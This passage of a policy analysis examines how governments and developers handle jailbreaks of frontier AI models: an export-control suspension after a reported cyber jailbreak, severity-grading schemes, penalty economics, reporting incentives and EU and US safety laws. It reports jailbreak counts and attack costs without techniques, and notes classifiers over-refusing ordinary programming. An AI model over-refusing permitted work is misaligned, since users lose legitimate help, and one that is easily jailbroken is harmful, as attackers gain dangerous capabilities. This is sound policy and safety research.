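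If the government was right, the classifier blocked one route to dangerous abilities but left others that could still be found. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* objects that a filter tuned to one known technique does nothing to stop techniques nobody has discovered yet.

Anthropic's other commitments may protect more people. It promised to give the government early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, notify officials of significant jailbreaks, and contribute staff and computing power to joint research. Early access lets government testers look for weaknesses before release, although Anthropic had already worked with them this way for nearly two years. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

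### Two proposals for grading jailbreaks

Part of the dispute arose because nobody had agreed how to measure a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic has since drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. CNAS had proposed its own criteria four days before the controls ended. Each uses four axes, and they partly overlap:

| Question | CJS scale | CNAS |
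|---|---|---|
| What does the attacker gain? | Capability gain, compared with existing tools | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request does it work on? | Breadth of capability gain | Universality |
| Does it last through long conversations and agent tasks? | No separate axis | Depth |
| How much work turns it into an attack? | Ease of weaponisation | No separate axis |
| How easily can others get it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |

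The CJS levels run from CJS-0 (none) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers add the scores from the four axes to get a provisional level. They can raise it if the total understates the danger, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop scoring and rate the jailbreak CJS-0.

Based on Anthropic's tests, the Amazon jailbreak would be rated CJS-0, no matter how easy it was to use. If it instead exposed abilities that only Mythos had, it would score near the top for capability gain and perhaps high overall. An independent laboratory could narrow the disagreement by testing the technique on harder vulnerabilities that no other model can find.

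Measuring jailbreaks against existing tools can let a competitor's negligence excuse a developer's own, because a jailbreak of the developer's model gets a lower rating if the competitor sells a similarly capable model with weak safeguards.

Adding the scores can also produce odd results. If every axis runs from 0 to 4, a jailbreak that helps attackers only slightly, but is broad, easy to use and public, could score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13. A secret one that gives expert-level help with many kinds of attack, but takes great skill to use, could score 4 + 4 + 0 + 0 = 8. Reviewers could raise the second rating but not lower the first.

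CNAS is more concerned with who decides how to respond to a jailbreak. It wants CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) to receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak and its variants, and try them on other companies' models. The government would then choose a response proportionate to the risk, from asking for a patch to requiring identity checks or cutting off public access. Such tests would have shown in June whether Fable 5 was unusually vulnerable.

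CNAS doesn't say how to score its axes, so two officials could still reach different answers. The CJS scale has more detailed scoring rules, but it comes from companies whose products would be rated on it, and it doesn't cover when a government should act. Officials could use a version of the scale inside the process CNAS describes.

### The cost of 18 days offline

Anthropic has not published what the suspension cost. Its annualised revenue was about $47 billion in May, according to AllMind, and more than $65 billion in July, according to Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*. At those rates the whole company earns $2.3 billion to $3.2 billion in 18 days. The loss depends on how much of that went missing:

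| Share of revenue lost | At the May rate | At the July rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $23 million | $32 million |
| 5% | $116 million | $160 million |
| 20% | $464 million | $641 million |

A share between 1% and 5% seems plausible, though this is a guess. Fable 5 had been on sale for less than four days, and customers could still use Anthropic's other models. The loss in profit would be smaller, because Anthropic didn't have to run Fable 5 and could use the computing power for something else. The estimate leaves out customers who chose a competitor that month and stayed, and the burden on Anthropic's customers, some of whom had to find and reroute every piece of software that relied on Fable 5.

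Investors had more reason to worry about another government order than about the lost sales. FutureSearch's pessimistic estimate of Anthropic's value 90 days ahead was about $627 billion during the ban and $720 billion once it ended, while its median estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. Weiss Ratings points out that Anthropic has not publicly shown that it can check users' nationality, so another immediate order could again mean a complete shutdown. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that government actions could reduce its revenue and damage its reputation (Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026)).

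### Does the penalty buy better safeguards?

The hypothetical developer, which earns $2 billion a year from one model, would lose about $49 million in profit if it had to withdraw that model for 18 days. If every case of serious misuse causing $2 billion of harm led to such a loss, the share of the harm that the developer bears would rise by about 2.5 percentage points. A developer that already bore 5% would raise its spending on jailbreak resistance from $4 million to about $7 million.

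The June order punished the discovery of a jailbreak rather than misuse. Penalties for discovery could come more often than penalties for misuse, but they encourage spending on safeguards only if better safeguards make them less likely. If the government suspended any model for which someone found a jailbreak, however minor, raising safeguards spending from $4 million to $53 million might reduce the yearly chance of suspension from 100% to 95%, saving the developer only $2.5 million on average.

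If the government acted only on severe jailbreaks, the same spending might reduce the chance of a suspension from 50% to 5% and save the developer $22 million. That would offset over half of the $38 million a year that the developer would otherwise lose by spending more. If the suspension lasted about 31 days, the savings from avoiding it would offset the whole loss.

A penalty that ignores severity can also lead developers to add the wrong protections. A developer can satisfy officials most quickly by blocking the reported technique and anything resembling it, even if this mainly stops defenders. Moussouris argued that removing the ability described in Amazon's report would inevitably make the model worse at repairing software.

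Better safeguards might not have prevented the suspension of Fable 5. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before the model came out. Anthropic had angered officials by giving access to the earlier Mythos model to about 50 organisations outside the government's approved list of 111. It was also in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Sacks denied that the earlier disputes had influenced the order. If they did, other developers have less reason to think that jailbreak resistance will protect them.

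### Did the order punish the better-protected developer?

By most measures, Fable 5 was harder to jailbreak than the models that stayed on sale. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 11 previously known jailbreaks worked on it, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. Hall's company, 0DIN, had only a few days to test Fable 5, so the true number is probably higher. GPT-5.5 remained available although AISI had found a universal jailbreak for it in April. The R Street Institute, a think tank, notes that the technique that prompted the order also worked on GPT-5.5, which faced no similar controls.

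An administration official told Axios that other models posed less of a threat because none was more capable than Mythos. There is a good argument for holding more capable models to a higher standard, since a jailbreak that costs $14,200 to find may be more dangerous on a model that can break into banks than a $100 jailbreak on one that can't. But the standard has to concern what the jailbreak unlocks. If the government withdraws a highly capable model over help that weaker models also give, it penalizes the developer for what the model could do, whether or not the safeguards blocked its more dangerous capabilities.

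### Reporting or concealment

Amazon reported the jailbreak to Anthropic, as security researchers normally do when they find a flaw. The government's reaction may make others hesitate to report jailbreaks. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage developers from being open with the government.

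Suppose the invented developer finds a jailbreak in its own model. If reporting it brings a 20% chance of an 18-day suspension, the expected cost is about $10 million. If the developer stays silent and there is a 5% chance that officials find out, the expected cost is $2.5 million. Staying silent therefore saves the developer an expected $7 million or more, unless the penalty for concealment is much larger than the cost of the suspension.

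A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the jailbreak or pause access. On that account, officials were punishing a slow response rather than the jailbreak. Punishing slow responses creates a better incentive because developers can respond quickly but can't prevent every jailbreak. It would work only if developers knew the rule in advance and had enough time and information to comply. Training the new classifier and getting approval took more than two weeks, so withdrawal was the only realistic way to meet a 90-minute deadline.

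The government could protect developers from suspension if they report jailbreaks promptly and fix them within an agreed time. Anthropic has opened a public channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Its new duty to notify officials will encourage honesty only if the company expects officials not to overreact to minor findings.

### What other developers did next

OpenAI announced on 26 June that it had delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and would first offer it to a small group of vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company didn't think the process was quite optimal (Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary testing process in the president's June executive order.

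The threat seems to have made developers more willing to let the US government see their models early. There is less evidence that it made them spend more on jailbreak resistance. OpenAI's models had strong safeguards before June. Export control experts also told Reuters that the rules don't cover software that people only use remotely, so the legal threat may be weaker than Kessler suggested.

Anthropic became more cooperative with Washington but did not give AISI its next models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, before their September release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The June order may not have influenced that decision, but AISI's testers, who had got furthest against Fable 5, lost the chance to find weaknesses in its successor before the public could use it.

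No later jailbreak is known to have led to a similar order. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed on sale after FAR.AI showed in July how cheaply an attacker could get their help with chemical weapons. Both models were worse at hacking than Mythos, which may explain why the Commerce Department didn't act against them, but a model doesn't need to be good at hacking to help with chemical weapons.

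## Judging whether laws require enough resistance

When the US government suspended Fable 5, no rule said how hard the model should have been to jailbreak. Legislators can write such a rule in advance. To judge whether a law will make developers spend more on jailbreak resistance, an analyst can ask four questions:

- Does the law name resistance to misuse?
- Does it set a level that every model must reach?
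- Does it require someone other than the developer to test the model?
- Would the penalty cost the developer more than complying?

In the running example, a developer that bears 5% of the harm spends $49 million a year less on safeguards than would best serve the public. Closing that gap would leave it $38 million a year worse off, so an annual fine would have to exceed that amount to change its decision. If regulators caught the developer only every other year, the fine would have to exceed $76 million.

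### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses such risk. Developers of these models must test them with simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

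The Act gives little detail about how to meet these duties, so the Commission published a Code of Practice that gives more. Following the Code is optional, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the Code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

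The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires safeguards that can withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them, and gives jailbreaking as an example. It often requires methods that are at least state of the art, but it doesn't specify an attack cost or a number of hours that a model must withstand. Each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and decides whether its model meets them.

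A "state of the art" requirement becomes stricter as the best developers improve. By July 2026, two developers had models on which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, so the Commission could argue that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell short of the requirement. Google had signed the whole Code in 2025, and SpaceXAI, then called xAI, had signed the safety chapter. But FAR.AI tested the models a few weeks before enforcement began, so its results show only what these companies did before they could be fined.

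The Code also generally requires independent evaluators to test the model. A developer can skip this step if the model is no riskier than one already assessed, or if the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the largest possible fine at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the invented developer, with revenue of $2 billion, that is $60 million. The developer would have a reason to close its spending gap if it faced at least a 63% chance each year of the maximum fine. A fine of half the maximum would not be enough even if it were certain. The Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and weigh how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

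The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market, which could cost far more than a fine. If the invented developer earns a quarter of its $1 billion profit in the EU, a year's exclusion would cost it $250 million. A 15% annual chance of that loss would justify the extra safeguards.

### What three American states require

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), has been in force since January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, both take effect in January 2027.

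The three laws share most of their wording. Their main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model. These developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. For each new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved.

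| Rules | Do they name jailbreaks? | Do they set a level? | Do they require outside testing? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Yes, in the Code | Only in general terms | Usually, under the Code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | No | No | No, but the developer must describe its approach | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | No | No | No, but the developer must describe its approach | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
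| Illinois SB 315 | No | No | A yearly audit from 2028, with no requirement to attack the model | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

The state laws also leave out much of the misuse that jailbreaks make possible. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon can count. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight", so however much damage it does, an attack on a hospital that a criminal directs throughout seems to fall outside the definition.

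The state laws are stricter than some developers' own policies in one respect. They exclude information that is already public in a similar form, but only if it comes from a source other than an AI model. A developer therefore can't dismiss a risk by pointing out that a competitor's model gives the same information.

Developers don't have to report most jailbreaks. If a researcher gets instructions for a chemical weapon from a model and nobody uses them, the developer has no critical safety incident to report. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that amendments to SB 53 limited some categories of incident to those that cause harm.

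### Following a plan or reaching a standard

A law that makes a developer follow its own safety framework can punish the safer company. Suppose one developer's framework requires two employees to spend a day trying to jailbreak each new model. They do so, find nothing, and the company releases a model that an outsider can jailbreak for $100. A second developer's framework requires 1,000 hours of expert attacks, but the developer stops after 900 to keep up with a rival. The second model is probably much harder to jailbreak, but only the second developer has violated its framework.

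A developer can reduce this danger by making vague promises. It can also change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer that finds its own safeguards too expensive can therefore legally lower its requirements.

A performance standard instead sets a required result for the model, whatever the developer promised. New York nearly adopted a broad one. The bill its legislature first passed would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law dropped the ban.

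It makes sense to start with plans because developers know more than legislators about their own models, and a fixed technical requirement could be out of date within months. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated frameworks in 2025, so legislators could build on an existing practice. Making these documents binding at least stops a company from advertising safeguards that it doesn't use. California and Illinois also protect safety staff who report violations.

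Illinois SB 315 adds an outside check, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work as intended. The bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The developer must give the auditor the unredacted documents and publish a redacted copy of the report. But the auditor checks compliance with the law, which mostly requires the developer to follow its own framework. The auditor would therefore catch the developer that stopped at 900 hours but could pass the one that promised one day of testing.

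### How the fines compare with the spending gap

New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, about 2% of the $49 million gap in the running example. At $3 million for each later violation, the developer would have to commit 13 of them in a year for the fines to exceed the $38 million it saves by spending less. If all three states fined it the maximum for the same repeated failure, it would pay $7 million.

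Legislators had considered much larger fines. An amendment cut New York's maximum fines by 90%, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California's maximum also fell from $10 million to $1 million. Under New York's original amounts, two repeat violations a year could have cost the developer more than closing its gap.

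The smaller fines may be enough to get developers to publish the documents. Suppose three employees can write them at a total cost of $1.5 million a year. A developer that skipped its framework and the reports for four new models could be fined $5 million for five violations in California alone. It would save money by producing the documents but still have little reason to promise expensive safeguards in them.

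### Whether disclosure can work alone

Disclosure changes a company's behaviour if the people who learn of a problem can do something about it and have a reason to. Customers who read a developer's framework have little reason to act on weak jailbreak resistance, because most of the harm falls on other people. Disclosure to officials looks more promising, since Kesari found that notifying regulators of data breaches reduced identity theft much more than notifying consumers did.

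Under the state laws, officials receive incident reports, but mostly after harm has occurred. These reports are exempt from public-records laws, and the states' annual summaries will combine and anonymise them. A hospital won't be able to tell from those summaries which developer's model attackers keep using.

The documents that developers must publish are also hard to compare, because each developer chooses its own tests and may remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. Removing the details of a working jailbreak is sensible. An independent estimate of how hard it is to jailbreak a model in each domain would be safer to publish than those details and much more useful, but no state requires one.

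Six months after SB 53 took effect, FAR.AI found that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were cheap to jailbreak. Neither model's developer necessarily broke the law, because it doesn't require models to withstand these jailbreaks. The law may still have improved safeguards elsewhere, but its disclosure requirements had clearly not brought every large developer's safeguards up to the level of the best.

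Disclosure can still help if courts, insurers or regulators use the information. In the running example, raising the developer's private share from 5% to 10% would increase its spending from $4 million to $10 million and save society $77 million a year. Publishing better information could be a cheap way to get part of that benefit. Even at a 10% share, though, the developer would spend $43 million less than the public optimum.

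### What the federal government has done

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary process for testing advanced models. It also created a clearinghouse, which Anthropic has promised to join, where government agencies handle software vulnerabilities. Developers can decline the testing without breaking any rule, though the Commerce Department's export controls on Fable 5 gave companies another reason to cooperate.

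The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is using older powers under consumer protection law. It confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies.

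The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A developer that exaggerated its jailbreak resistance might be deceiving customers, but one that admitted its safeguards were weak would be harder to accuse of deception. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can put the company under an order and seek large penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 privacy order, so a developer under an FTC order could eventually face penalties far larger than the state fines.

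Members of Congress have also made three major proposals, none of which is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They would leave stronger state laws in place.

The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill to require independent audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. A revised version from Representative Lori Trahan sets no binding federal safety standards. A developer could therefore undergo every required check without having to reach a particular level of jailbreak resistance.

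The bill as introduced would have the government license private organisations to verify and audit developers. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports this approach because verifiers would compete for business and lose it if they became known for slow or incompetent work. But developers may also prefer lenient verifiers, just as software vendors looked for lenient laboratories under the Common Criteria. The government would therefore need to check the verifiers' work and revoke the licences of those that pass weak models.

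Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. That requirement could create a stronger incentive than any state fine, because a month's delay would cost the hypothetical developer about $83 million in profit. Its effect on jailbreak resistance would depend on what officials tested and what results they accepted.

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see failures that never reach the public. Its liability rule covers a model's unintended actions against third parties, so it may not cover a jailbreak in which the model does what a criminal asks. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

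### Setting a minimum that anyone can test

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) proposes a compromise in which developers would still write their own frameworks, but the federal government would set minimum standards for them and independent organisations would check compliance. Anthropic has also called for strong regulation that applies equally to all leading developers. It has a commercial reason to want this, since competitors with weaker safeguards would have to spend more to catch up.

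For jailbreaks, one possible minimum is FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, which tests models against known attacks. Regulators could improve on the present situation without knowing the ideal level of spending. Suppose a standard led the developer in the running example to spend $15 million a year instead of $4 million. After subtracting the losses it avoids, the developer's own costs would rise by about $5 million, and society would save $112 million. An 8% annual chance of the EU's maximum fine of $60 million would be enough to make the developer comply.

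The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that evaluations and audits of this kind depend on methods that don't exist yet. It was criticising OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, which covers many severe risks. FAR.AI has already compared four models using a method it published, and this weakens the objection for known jailbreaks. The objection is stronger for attacks by patient experts, because the results depend heavily on who does the testing.

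Another problem is finding enough qualified auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for rapidly increasing their number and overseeing their work. It also recommends auditing the whole company as well as individual models. Attacking the public version of Claude, for example, would not have revealed that Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers were switched off for its contractors.

Developers might train their models to pass the test and neglect other attacks. Regulators could make this harder by keeping some attacks secret and changing them for each model. Timm and colleagues found that a model's weak points were similar whether a computer combined jailbreak techniques at random or an expert chose them. Across ten pairs of domain and model, covering Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the success rates of the random and expert-chosen attacks had a correlation of 0.93, out of a maximum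 of 1. A cheap random test may therefore predict part of what an expert would find. But both sets of attacks used the same 67 techniques, so a model could resist those and still fail against new ones.

The fixed costs of meeting a standard would burden small developers most. The state laws exempt small companies from most duties, but an attacker can choose any sufficiently capable model, including a small company's. Supporters of a standard can reply that the necessary defences are public and have become cheaper to run. A government could also pay for small developers' tests and apply the standard only to models with dangerous abilities.

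Strict rules for hosted models could lead attackers to switch to open-weight or foreign ones. A state can apply its law to a foreign company that sells within its borders, but it can't recall model files that people have already downloaded. This weakens the case for a standard but doesn't necessarily defeat it. If open-weight models would allow 60% of the harm in the running example anyway, the $15 million standard would still save society $38 million a year. It would stop being worthwhile only if that share reached about 91%.

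Honest customers may also move to foreign models if a standard leads American developers to block too many requests. The easiest way to pass a test of jailbreak resistance is to refuse every question about chemistry or hacking, and Anthropic's classifier blocked more ordinary programming after the June order. A regulator could discourage excessive refusals by also testing models on harmless requests and limiting how many they may refuse. In the running example, the $15 million standard would still be worthwhile if the extra refusals cost honest users less than $112 million a year, or about 5.6% of what they pay the developer.
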